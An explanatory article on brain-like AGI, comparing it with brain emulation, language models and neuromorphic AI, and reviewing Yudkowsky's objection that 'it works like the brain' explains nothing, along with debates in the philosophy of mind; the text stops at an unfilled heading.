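# Brain-like AGI: whether it is a realistic route to advanced AI, and why some safety researchers reject it

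## What brain-like AGI is and how it differs from other routes

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would learn and make decisions by much the same methods as the human brain. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can figure out and do the range of things capable people can, including things nobody prepared it for. "General" refers to the sort of ability that let people reach the moon without any evolved talent for space travel. It does not mean that the AI could solve every problem, which no algorithm can do.

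The most prominent account of brain-like AGI is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute. He revised the opening post in June 2026. Byrnes argues that something in the human brain and its surroundings gives people common sense and the ability to figure things out. He defines brain-like AGI as computer code with similar algorithmic ingredients, able to do the same intelligent things for the same underlying reasons. Programmers could find those ingredients by reverse-engineering the brain or discover them independently, so a team that had never studied neuroscience could, in principle, build a brain-like AGI.

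Under this definition, brain-like AGI need not be conscious, have a body, or contain spiking neurons (simulated cells that signal in brief pulses, as real ones do). Some critics hold that intelligence requires a body. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, answers that if some aspect of having a body turns out to matter, programmers can supply a virtual body or a robot. Brain-like AGI also need not be humanlike in character, and Byrnes expects it to have radically nonhuman motives unless its designers find a way to prevent this.

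### Four ways to get a machine that plays bridge

Suppose a woman called Anna has learned to play bridge, and somebody wants a machine that plays it too.

One option is to copy Anna through whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. An emulation of Anna would bid as she does, overreach when she would, and remember who taught her the game. Its builders might not understand how she does any of this. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) hypothesize that builders need only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment.

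Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish emulating a system from simulating it. If x(t) is the brain's state at time t and I is its inputs, then its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule also matches f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. This definition is hard to apply strictly to chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow until the two histories diverge, and the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's error stay below the brain's own noise.

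Human emulation remains a long way off. The executive summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025; reproduced in full in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*) counts two complete connectomes (maps of the neurons and their connections) of adult fruit flies. Nobody had yet recorded the individual pulses of nearly every neuron at once in any animal's whole brain.

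A large language model, or LLM, copies none of the mechanisms in Anna's brain. Its developers first train a neural network to predict text, including bridge manuals, newspaper columns and records of play. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Most of what it takes from people is their writing. Max Schons, who led the emulation survey, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that LLMs are "in a sense" brain simulators, whereas an emulation would replicate the architecture that gave rise to the behaviour.

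Neuromorphic AI copies some features of the brain's design but not the whole. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, described an example in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. His team programmed artificial neurons to fire at different rates, as real ones do, and found in preliminary work that the networks learned better. A bridge program with that feature would be neuromorphic even if everything else about it were conventional. Engineers also often use the word for computer chips that imitate neurons, and a commenter on *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "neuromorphic AGI" for the kind of AGI that Byrnes studies. Much of the research that copies individual features of the brain, or uses AI models to study brains, is called NeuroAI.

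A brain-like AGI would begin knowing nothing about bridge, as Anna once did. Its designers would have copied the way she learned, which involved playing hands, forming expectations, noticing when they were wrong, planning several tricks ahead, and wanting to win. It would develop its own style and have no memory of Anna's teacher. The same learning system would also have to be able to learn contract law or how to run a shop, because a system that could learn only bridge would not be an AGI.

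Real systems may not fit neatly into these categories. Byrnes compares the situation to guessing in 1870 what flying machines would look like. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds closely, but they left out the flapping and took the propeller from airships.

### How deep the copying should go

"Works like the brain" can mean several things. The usual way to separate them comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Marr held that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at more than one level, and Boza, in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, reproduces the questions he attached to each. The computational level covers what the goal of the computation is and why it is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure turns one into the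 other. The implementational level covers what physically carries out the procedure. Marr's own example was a cash register. At the computational level it adds, at the algorithmic level it uses ordinary digits and carries the one, and at the implementational level it uses metal wheels or electronic circuits.

(The scheme at first had four levels. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, separated mechanisms such as adders and memories from the hardware underneath, and later writers ran the two together.)

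Whole brain emulation simulates the brain from the lowest level up, in the hope that this will also reproduce the upper levels. Brain-like AGI tries to reproduce only the upper two levels, the computation and the algorithm. Marr's framework gives this approach some support, since he thought the levels were only loosely related, so the same computation could run in very different materials. But Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, also argued that the best algorithm depends on the equipment, which complicates the case for copying the brain's algorithms. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory would compute it with one algorithm, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates would use a very different one. The brain's procedures may suit slow cells working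 in enormous numbers at once, so a programmer who knew exactly what the brain computes might still do better to compute it another way on a chip.

People who look to the brain for guidance differ over what level of detail to study. Byrnes works mostly at a high level, on questions such as what the brain's learning is scored on, and deliberately says little about exactly how the cortex learns. The researcher Peter Stratton, a guest on Brain Inspired's *BI 184 Peter Stratton*, looks at a lower level, somewhere between algorithm and implementation, for principles that brains use and current AI lacks.

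### Learning algorithms, trained models and rewards

A second distinction matters as much as Marr's. Take a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. It contains a neural network with, say, ten million adjustable numbers called weights, and at the start these are random, so its answers are worthless. A programmer shows it a labelled photograph and measures the error, L, between its answer and the label. For each weight w, the training program works out how much the error would change if w changed slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

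w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. After a great many photographs the answers become good.

The rule on that line is the learning algorithm, and the ten million numbers it produces are the trained model. The rule is short and was written by a person, while the numbers come from training and are very hard to interpret. Someone who wants to make another classifier needs the rule, the layout of the network and a supply of photographs, but doesn't need to understand the numbers.

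In his second post, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start life without useful content and acquire it from experience. Together with their associated structures, these regions make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. On this hypothesis, the genes supply rules for learning and for producing outputs, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the speed of learning. Anna's knowledge of bridge is part of the trained model, as is most of what makes an adult brain hard to understand, so Byrnes thinks someone could build AGI without understanding all of it. Many evolutionary psychologists reject the hypothesis because they think evolution has equipped the cortex with specialised content from the start.

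The cat-and-dog program receives the right answer with every photograph, but right answers are rarely available in life. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a score for how well it went, and changes so as to get higher scores in future. The reward function produces the score. For a bridge program, it might give one point for a win and nothing for a loss. According to Byrnes, the human reward function treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and it centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep beneath the cortex. He traces even the desire for justice back to it, directly or indirectly.

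He adds that the brain's version is "model-based", meaning that it learns to predict an action's results and so can try out a plan in imagination first. It is also "actor-critic", meaning that one part chooses what to do while another estimates how well things are going. When a reader asked what makes an algorithm brain-like, Byrnes said this combination was probably the biggest single thing, but conceded that it covers a thousand different designs.

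A system like this does nothing sensible without a reward. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a model-based game-playing program, which would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero. Whoever builds a brain-like AGI will therefore have to give it a reward function, and Byrnes's safety argument starts from the claim that nobody knows what that function should be.

Developers use reinforcement learning on LLMs too, after the text-prediction stage, so it does not by itself separate brain-like AGI from LLMs. The dispute is over where the abilities come from. Byrnes holds that LLMs get theirs overwhelmingly from imitating human text.

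### Why the brain attracts imitators

The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly twice the power of an LED bulb. Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that no neural network could ever run on so little. The comparison is hard to make because nobody has settled whether the brain's energy use should include a lifetime of learning, or the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before it. Some of the brain's efficiency also presumably comes from its living cells, which belong to Marr's bottom level, and a brain-like algorithm on ordinary chips would lack that advantage. But it might not need to be as efficient as the brain. A machine that drew a thousand times the brain's power would use 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, far less than the wage of the person whose work it could do.

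A better reason for interest is that children learn to talk from far less data than the largest language models use. Someone who heard three words a second for sixteen hours a day from birth to age eighteen would hear about 1.1 billion words, and real children hear far fewer. The largest language models train on trillions. This suggests that children's learning algorithm gets more out of each sentence.

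There are two reasons to be cautious about that inference. First, children take in much more than words, and Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds of sights, sounds and touch. Second, if the cortex starts with useful content, as people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" believe, then part of the child's training data came with the genes, and an engineer who copied only the learning rule would not get the child's efficiency.

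People also never stop learning. Anna improves with each evening of bridge. An LLM's developers usually train it, fix its weights and release it. It can use whatever appears in the conversation, and other software can store notes for it to reread, but its weights don't change until the developers train it again. A brain-like AGI would keep changing as it ran. It is difficult to measure how much this difference matters. Byrnes has described the ability he has in mind as figuring out a new idea or domain on the fly, and admits that hardly any particular task can test for it, because the AI may already know how to do the task. Ramaswamy's group has proposed using signals modelled on neuromodulators, the slow-acting chemicals that spread through the brain and adapt it to new situations, and this might help an AI keep learning.

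### Three questions that often get mixed up

Brain-like AGI raises three questions that can have different answers: whether anyone can build it, whether it would arrive before the other routes or instead of them, and whether anyone should try. Arguments go wrong when they treat evidence on one question as evidence on another. For instance, a child's ability to learn from little data suggests that better learning algorithms exist, but it is very weak evidence about who will find them first and no evidence about whether they would be safe.

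On feasibility, Byrnes thinks the relevant principles are few enough to find, and Stratton thinks that working out how brains combine their operations is the same task as working out how to make better AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, objects that "it works like the brain" can feel like an explanation without predicting anything specific. Other critics say neuroscience, or the philosophy of mind, is too unsettled to guide a design.

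People who expect LLMs to reach AGI first can accept that the brain's methods would work and still consider them irrelevant. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI is already discovering new routes to intelligence rather than re-creating human biology. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it might take more or less time.

Some researchers want machines with the brain's efficiency and flexibility, and see no special reason not to pursue brain-like AGI. But Byrnes, who has done more than most to spell out the idea, compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, and thinks brain-like AGI will probably kill everyone if it comes.

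## The objection that "it works like the brain" explains nothing

Yudkowsky's objection began as a point about biology. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, an August 2007 blog post, he asked readers to imagine looking at their hands before anybody knew about cells or biochemistry. Dissection shows that a hand contains muscles, but not why muscles move and clay doesn't. Vitalists answered that a special force in living matter, the *élan vital*, makes it move.

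Nobody could use that answer to predict anything new. Suppose a vitalist wants to know whether a working muscle gives off heat or absorbs it. He may already know from having felt a warm arm after exercise, but he can't work it out from élan vital, which fits a cold arm equally well. Yudkowsky calls such a theory "a disguised hypothesis of maximum entropy", meaning that it assigns equal probability to every possible outcome.

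Some invented numbers show why this is a fault. A biochemist who thinks that muscles burn fuel and waste part of the energy might put the chance of heat at 99%, while the vitalist can only say 50%. If a thermometer then shows heat, the evidence favours the biochemist by 0.99 to 0.50, or about two to one. After ten separate correct predictions of this kind, it favours him by 1.98¹⁰, or more than 900 to one. The biochemist's theory can gain this support because it could also have lost support. If the muscle had turned cold on the first test, the evidence would have favoured the vitalist by 50 to one.

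Yudkowsky lists four signs of a mysterious answer. The answer stops people's curiosity without helping them predict anything. It describes no mechanism, only a substance or force that does whatever needs explaining. The people who offer it are proud that ordinary science cannot explain the subject. And the subject remains as mysterious as it was before. He quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who held that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond" any science so far attempted. He also cites the physician in a Molière comedy who explains that a sleeping drug works by its "dormitive potency".

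The third sign is about the people who believe a theory, and a proud person can still hold a true one. The objection therefore depends mostly on the first sign, the demand that an explanation rule out some outcomes.

Readers objected that even vitalism ruled something out. By Yudkowsky's own account, it suffered a major blow when the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, without using any living thing. That result could hardly have damaged a theory compatible with everything. Yudkowsky called this a fair point and conceded that a theory of this type does forbid one thing, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. A mysterious answer can therefore rule out one dramatic event and still not help with the many ordinary questions a working theory would settle.

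### From muscles to minds

Three months later Yudkowsky applied the point to AI in a parable, *Artificial Addition* (2007). In an imaginary world, people add by instinct, much as real people see, without knowing how they do it. Their calculators store tables of sums that experts typed in, and if someone asks for two hundred plus two hundred, the machine returns an error. The experts disagree about how to improve it. One wants to enter more sums, and another wants a machine that picks up sums by reading the Web. A third says that calculators need as much computing power as a brain, and works out when they will have it. A fourth says that neural networks are just like the human brain, so people can train them to add without understanding how the networks do it. None of them looks for the procedure for adding, the one Marr's cash register follows.

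The parable is biased, though, because readers already know that addition has a short rule, which makes every other approach look silly. Nobody knows whether intelligence has such a rule. Language models have also since learned to add from text on the Web, which was one of the parable's joke proposals.

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), Yudkowsky criticized the reasoning of neural-network enthusiasts. He wrote that the units in an artificial network resemble real neurons the way a ball bearing resembles a foot. Earthworms have real neurons, but they can't hold a conversation. He called the method "science by voodoo doll" because it relies on a likeness to produce an effect. A computer chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, and the designer could explain this to someone who had never seen an abacus. Yudkowsky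 similarly asked AI builders to explain, without mentioning brains, how their design would produce intelligence.

This lack of explanation matters when a system fails. If an adding circuit outputs 5 for 2 + 2, an engineer can trace the fault. But if a network turns out not to be intelligent, and its builder's only reason for hope was that brains are also massively parallel, the builder has no account of how the network should have worked and so can't find what went wrong.

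(One reader asked whether anyone then working on AI could pass this test. Yudkowsky had said that nobody would succeed in designing AI without passing it.)

Yudkowsky also used flight as a comparison in *Failure by Analogy* and its sequel, *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008). Early inventors built machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs, and the machines stayed on the ground. An aeroplane gets lift because its wings push air downwards as it moves forward, and it would fly just as well if birds had never existed. The sequel describes a worse version of the mistake, in which people praise the resemblance. They call neural networks flexible, creative and decentralised "just like democracies", and the good feeling replaces an explanation of what the network will do.

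Birds did help the Wright brothers, who watched them, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and then made calculations that didn't depend on them. Several readers replied that analogies are good for generating guesses. Yudkowsky had already allowed this in mathematics, where an analogy suggests a theorem and somebody then proves it. In engineering, testing can take the place of proof. An inventor can reasonably try flapping wings because birds have them, and try something else when they fail, but he would be wrong to promise that they will work before he has tested them.

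### What the brain's existence proves

The last of these posts, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), covers five plans for building AI without knowing how intelligence works:

- buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it
- wait for the Internet to become so complex that intelligence emerges
- type in an enormous number of common-sense facts
- scan a brain and duplicate its parts
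- rerun evolution on a computer

Yudkowsky concedes that the brain scan and the evolution would eventually work, although the evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

He had to concede that the objection doesn't apply to a brain scan. People are made of ordinary matter and have general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible, and a copy that was accurate in every relevant respect would have it too. This is a good argument for whole brain emulation, whose builders copy everything and don't need to know which parts matter. It is a much weaker argument for brain-like AGI, whose builders leave out most of the brain. They have to explain why the parts they kept are enough, and the fact that the whole brain is intelligent doesn't explain that.

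The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on AI for several years, doubted that there was a compact insight to find. He wrote under the post that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and that mastering such a system means mastering its details. He added that the record of great insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them in reasonable time are separate questions. If Hanson is right, the comparison with flight is misleading, because intelligence may have no principle like lift that would let engineers stop studying the brain.

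### The argument in steps

Together the posts amount to roughly this argument:

1. A reason to expect a design to be intelligent has to make intelligence more likely than it would otherwise be.
2. "It works like the brain" reports that the design shares some feature with the brain, without showing how that feature produces intelligence.
3. Things that share one feature often differ in others, as the nervous systems of earthworms and people do.
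4. So "it works like the brain" is, on its own, a very weak reason to expect intelligence.
5. Very few possible designs are intelligent, and a builder with no good reason to expect success is unlikely to hit on one of them.
6. So a design whose builder can say only that it works like the brain will almost certainly fail.

Someone can accept the fourth line, which is a modest conclusion about reasons, and still reject the sixth, which is a bold prediction about machines. Much of the later disagreement over these posts comes from treating the two as one claim.

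The modest conclusion holds up fairly well. Its weakest support is the claim about shared features, since similarity is often decent evidence. A person who crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably expect another log to work. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was dismissing some similarities as "surface" when other people could see they were deep. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that by the time people can safely rely on a similarity, they usually have some idea of what is going on inside. That seems right for minds. A similarity is strong evidence if it lies in the parts that produce intelligence, and identifying those parts requires some theory or some experiments.

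The bold conclusion is weaker, because it treats the builder as someone shooting blindfolded at a distant target. Yudkowsky uses that image in *Artificial Addition*, and a reader replied that shooting at random is still more likely to hit than not shooting at all. Builders can also do better than shooting at random by looking where each shot lands and adjusting. The Montgolfier brothers thought that smoke, rather than hot air, lifted their balloons, but they could see what rose and what didn't, and they flew a balloon in 1783.

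### Two claims about the cortex

Suppose a company says its machine will be intelligent because it is built like the cortex. "Like the cortex" could refer to layers of cells, signals sent in brief pulses, the same circuit repeated many times, or a dozen other things. If the machine failed, that wouldn't disprove the claim, because the company could say the machine wasn't enough like the cortex. Even a success wouldn't show which likeness was responsible. The claim also doesn't help anyone predict how much data the machine will need, which tasks it will do badly, or what will happen if an engineer removes a part.

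Now suppose the company says that its machine learns as animals do, by revising its expectations only in proportion to how wrong they were. That can be written as a rule:

ΔV = α(λ − V_total)

Here ΔV is the change in how strongly a signal makes the learner expect food, α is the speed of learning, and λ is the outcome, which is 1 for food and 0 for none. V_total is how strongly the learner expected food, given all the signals present.

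A learner hears a tone before each meal until the tone alone produces full expectation, so that V = 1. Then a light comes on along with the tone, and the same meal follows. V_total is already 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light gains no value, however many times the learner sees it. A rival rule that strengthens every signal present whenever food arrives would increase the light's value at every meal.

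A researcher can decide between them by switching on the light by itself and checking whether the learner expects food. The psychologist Leon Kamin ran this kind of experiment on rats in the 1960s, using electric shocks instead of food. Rats that had already learned to fear one signal learned very little about a second signal added to it. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the error rule in 1972, partly to account for such results, so Kamin's experiment was not an independent test of it. But anyone can repeat the procedure on another species or on the company's machine, and a strong response to the light would be evidence against the rule.

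Only the first of the company's claims is a mysterious answer. The second describes a mechanism and can be used to predict what will happen in a case nobody has yet looked at. It could still be false, or true of animals but useless for AGI. A program of a few lines can follow the rule, and nobody would call that program intelligent. To get from the rule to AGI, the company would need to make many more claims about what the machine represents, how it plans and what it tries to obtain, and defend each one separately.

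### Who has made the charge against brain-like AGI

Yudkowsky's posts of 2007 and 2008 were aimed at the neural-network enthusiasts of his day and of the decades before, not at Byrnes's account of brain-like AGI, which appeared in 2022. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he calls these enthusiasts the New Connectionists. He says they had spent years listing the faults of older AI programs that reasoned with hand-written logic, but never asked the logicians to explain step by step how their deductions would add up to intelligence, because they couldn't have answered the same question themselves. The philosopher Colin Allen, in a commentary on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), also says that Yudkowsky accuses the early believers in intelligent neural networks of wishful thinking.

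One commenter under *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* called its target a strawman and asked where all the researchers were who expected a vat of badly simulated neurons to become intelligent. Yudkowsky named a project called Artificial Development, which he said had received millions of dollars, and added that "neurovoodoo" had been popular in the 1980s. The commenter accepted this. Yudkowsky then said he had nothing but respect for people who model biology carefully to understand neurons or to solve particular tasks, so his objection did not extend to everyone who learns from the brain.

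Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Samuel Nellessen, who have backgrounds in neuroscience and cognitive science, applied this objection to brain-like AGI by name in *"Brain enthusiasts" in AI Safety* (2022). They advise students from those fields on whether to work on AI safety, under both a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, they write that brain-like AGI "is not on the table" and class attempts to build it as mysterious answers to mysterious questions. Their reason is that people are even more confused about the brain than about AI safety.

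They say that they were torn between "the brain is useless" and "the brain is all you need", and the same article recommends Byrnes's series as something students could usefully work on. Nellessen's follow-up, *Confusion about neuroscience/cognitive science as a danger*, leaves the matter open, raising the possibility that some properties of the brain are "convergent", meaning that any intelligent agent would need them. If so, an AGI would probably have those properties whether or not its builders had studied brains.

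Kirchner and Nellessen's reason also doesn't quite support the charge. Someone who is badly confused about the brain can still make a definite claim about it that an experiment could show to be wrong. Nobody knew much biochemistry in the vitalists' time, but the vitalists had the further problem that their answer gave them no reason to find out more. Deep confusion about the brain is a good reason to expect slow progress on brain-like AGI, but that is a different objection, and it depends on how much neuroscientists know.

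Yudkowsky also argued that the brain is a poor design to copy. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, printed in the same volume as *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he called the human brain "a completely crap design". His example was the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to check a simple rule, and most choose wrongly. He said that nobody trying to build a better intelligence would want one that worked like that. This objection assumes that people know enough about how the brain works to criticise its design, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that "like the brain" tells us nothing.

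The same objection can also apply to sceptics. Someone who says that engineers will never reproduce the brain's abilities because the brain is too mysterious has also given a mysterious answer. Yudkowsky warns in the same post that people mistake their own ignorance for knowledge that a problem can't be solved. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes the point with an imaginary argument about early aviation, in which doubters correctly list many differences between birds and flying machines, such as flapping, but aeroplanes flew despite those differences.

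### How the posts have aged

Most leading AI systems are now enormous neural networks that learn from data, and their developers can't explain most of what the networks have learned. In December 2012, during a group rereading of old posts on the forum LessWrong, MinibearRex (2012) summarised *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* as saying that anyone who wants to make real progress must truly understand what they are trying to make. The only person to reply wrote "No you don't" and pointed out that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives.

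Deep learning's builders understood the learning algorithm well, but they didn't understand the trained model. They could watch the error fall during training, just as the Montgolfiers could see whether their balloon rose. Yudkowsky partly allows for this in *Failure By Affective Analogy*, where he says he isn't asking designers to write out a program's internal state in advance. But he does ask for a good idea of how, specifically, the good results will come about, and the people who scaled up language models had only a rough one.

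People on LessWrong have argued for years about whether Yudkowsky predicted that neural networks would fail or only said that their likeness to the brain was a bad reason for confidence. Some of them did so under *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to a podcast interview. His defenders point to the dialogue that opens *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, in which a man says that neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that they solve problems, but replies that if you don't know how your AI works, "that is not good. It is bad." Later in the post he says that the belief that one can build AI without understanding intelligence is "not necessarily false". Defenders add that the networks of 2008 were very different from today's, and that just making them bigger would not have achieved much without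 better architectures.

Critics quote other lines, such as "Until you know your idea will work, it won't" from *Artificial Addition*. *Failure By Affective Analogy* makes a similar claim. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, an enthusiast builds a massively parallel network and waits for intelligence to emerge, "And nothing happens. Why should it?" Yudkowsky promises success for only two of the five plans in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, the brain scan and evolution. He makes no such promise for running neural networks on a big computer. Some defenders have suggested that he privately expected more from neural networks and kept quiet for safety reasons. The critics reply that someone with that motive could have avoided the subject.

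The critics have the stronger case here. Yudkowsky wrote more than once, with few qualifications, that designs of this sort would fail, and it is hard to imagine someone who foresaw the last fifteen years writing that. But his mistake was making so confident a prediction. The success of neural networks doesn't show that being like a brain was a good reason to expect it, any more than a winning lottery ticket shows that the buyer's lucky number was a good reason to buy it.

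Some people do draw that further lesson, arguing that those who were optimistic about neural networks because of the brain were right to be. Their argument is reasonable where the optimism was specific. A forecast that networks would show humanlike abilities at about the size of a human brain gives a quantity and could have been proved wrong, so it isn't a mysterious answer, whether or not it was accurate. The looser claim that neural networks would work because they were like brains is harder to defend, because the likeness is disputed. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks. If he is right, deep learning is mostly evidence that a machine can become very capable without resembling the brain much, which doesn't support the argument that AGI must be brain-like.

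Yudkowsky has since shifted his emphasis from whether opaque systems will work to what happens when they do. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares still hold that people could in principle understand intelligence, and note that claims to the contrary have a very poor record in the sciences (*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*). On another page, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they call the researchers who study trained models "the biochemists of AI". Engineers have built systems that work, but the understanding that the 2007 post compared to biochemistry is still to come.

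### Labels and mechanisms

The objection works against anyone whose only argument is "it works like the brain", but it has no force against someone who names a mechanism and accepts the consequences. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, describes its author's 2016 proposal that evolution built many specialised cost functions into the brain, each a way of scoring errors, and that these train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. Neuroscientists can look for such signals and may not find them. Byrnes's hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch can be refuted in the same way.

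Byrnes's account is more specific in some places than in others, and it leaves open the exact rule by which the cortex learns. He claims that such a learning algorithm exists and that somebody could find it, and he acknowledges that the design is incomplete without it. If he claimed instead that a machine would be intelligent because it contained "the cortex's learning algorithm", and said nothing more about the algorithm, he would be close to the vitalist who treated élan vital as a complete explanation.

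## Whether AGI design must wait for the philosophy of mind

Even a builder who names every mechanism in a design has to choose those mechanisms from the thousands of processes in a brain. Some critics think nobody can yet make that choice. They say it requires knowing which processes amount to thinking, and there is no agreed account of what thought, meaning or consciousness is.

Neurons use the gas nitric oxide as a signal. Most chemical signals cross a narrow gap from one cell to the next, but nitric oxide drifts through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that silicon replacements for neurons would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth repeats her example in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). A rough approximation of the gas might be enough if thinking is a pattern of signals among neurons, but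 no approximation will help if only living tissue can think, because the program leaves out the tissue too. More data about nitric oxide would not show which view is right.

The worry extends to which parts of the brain to model. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, a post on the blog of the technology company Galois, opens with the philosopher John Searle's warning that treating the neuron as the brain's basic unit may be like treating the molecule as the basic unit of a car. The post adds that people have always compared the brain to their latest technology, from hydraulics in Descartes's day to electricity, telegraph wires and now computers, so the current comparison is probably wrong too. That history is weaker evidence than it looks, since nerves do carry electrical signals. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, argues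 that today's theory of computation is itself too narrow. Mathematicians deliberately made it narrower than cognition, and Kirkpatrick holds that bringing neuroscience and AI together will take a new kind of computing.

### Intelligence and consciousness

"Thinking" can mean intelligence or consciousness, and the argument is much stronger for consciousness. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, borrowing the phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An ant that learns its way home across a desert has some intelligence by this definition. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there probably is for a bat and probably isn't for a stone.

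In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing wrote that he found consciousness mysterious but didn't believe anyone had to solve the mystery before answering that question.

Intelligence and consciousness may still be connected in practice. Feeling regret, as opposed to disappointment, plausibly requires being able to compare what one did with what one might have done. Seth also lists abilities that seem closely tied to consciousness in people and that have been hard to achieve in AI: coping with new situations, judging one's own knowledge, and learning from little data. These are much the same abilities that attract people to brain-like AGI, so a builder who pursued them might produce consciousness without meaning to.

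### What each view would ask of a builder

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. On this view, which Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, pain is whatever state is caused by injury, leads to wincing and avoidance, and interacts with beliefs and desires. Computational functionalists add that the relevant organisation is a computation, so a suitable program would have a mind. Someone building a mind would then have to reproduce the right internal organisation as well as the right answers. Functionalism alone doesn't specify how detailed that reproduction must be, or whether it must include what nitric oxide does in the brain.

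The usual argument for functionalism is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces the neurons of Anna, the bridge player, one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Anna goes on bidding as before. It seems odd to suppose that her experience fades while her behaviour stays the same, so the silicon brain is presumably conscious. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, because if consciousness depends on living cells, it would fade as they were replaced. Anna still plays bridge in Block's version, so both sides assume she remains intelligent and disagree about whether she remains conscious.

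Cao and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raise an objection that matters more to engineers. They doubt that silicon parts could ever match neurons, because a neuron's signals are hard to separate from its chemistry. Some neurons, for instance, seem to fire partly to stop damaging chemicals from building up inside them. Adrian Thompson found a similar dependence in electronics when he used a process modelled on evolution to configure computer chips, and some of the resulting circuits worked only at particular temperatures. An evolved brain may well depend on its materials in a similar way. That would be a problem for anyone trying to copy it part by part, but an engineer who only needs a circuit to do the same job can design a different one.

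Searle objects that a program only manipulates symbols. In his best-known example, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The people outside think he is fluent, but he understands nothing, and Searle held that a computer running the same rules would understand nothing either. On this view, simulating a process is not the same as having it, just as a computer that simulates rain doesn't get wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic. For a builder of AGI, though, the important fact is that the room gives good answers. If Searle's argument works, it shows that a machine could be fully competent and understand nothing.

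Seth defends biological naturalism, a term he takes from Searle and uses for the claim that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Predictions about signals from inside the body serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits, and he thinks emotions are how this regulation feels. The work of staying alive continues down to the single cell, which constantly rebuilds itself, unlike a car factory, which doesn't produce itself. He concludes that a conscious machine would have to be in some sense alive, though not necessarily made from carbon.

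Seth admits that his case isn't watertight and may be wrong altogether. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, someone could build a system with those properties without creating life.

Supporters of embodied cognition think that minds depend on having a body and living in an environment. In the mild version, an AI has to act in a world and see the results in order to learn properly, which it could do with a robot or simulated body. Stronger versions require the body to be at risk. They hold that an animal's goals come from its own need to survive, and that a robot whose designers chose its goals has no such need, even if it simulates hunger. Seth acknowledges that virtual bodies should be enough if computation is sufficient for consciousness, so this disagreement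 partly repeats the one over functionalism.

### A trial of two theories of consciousness

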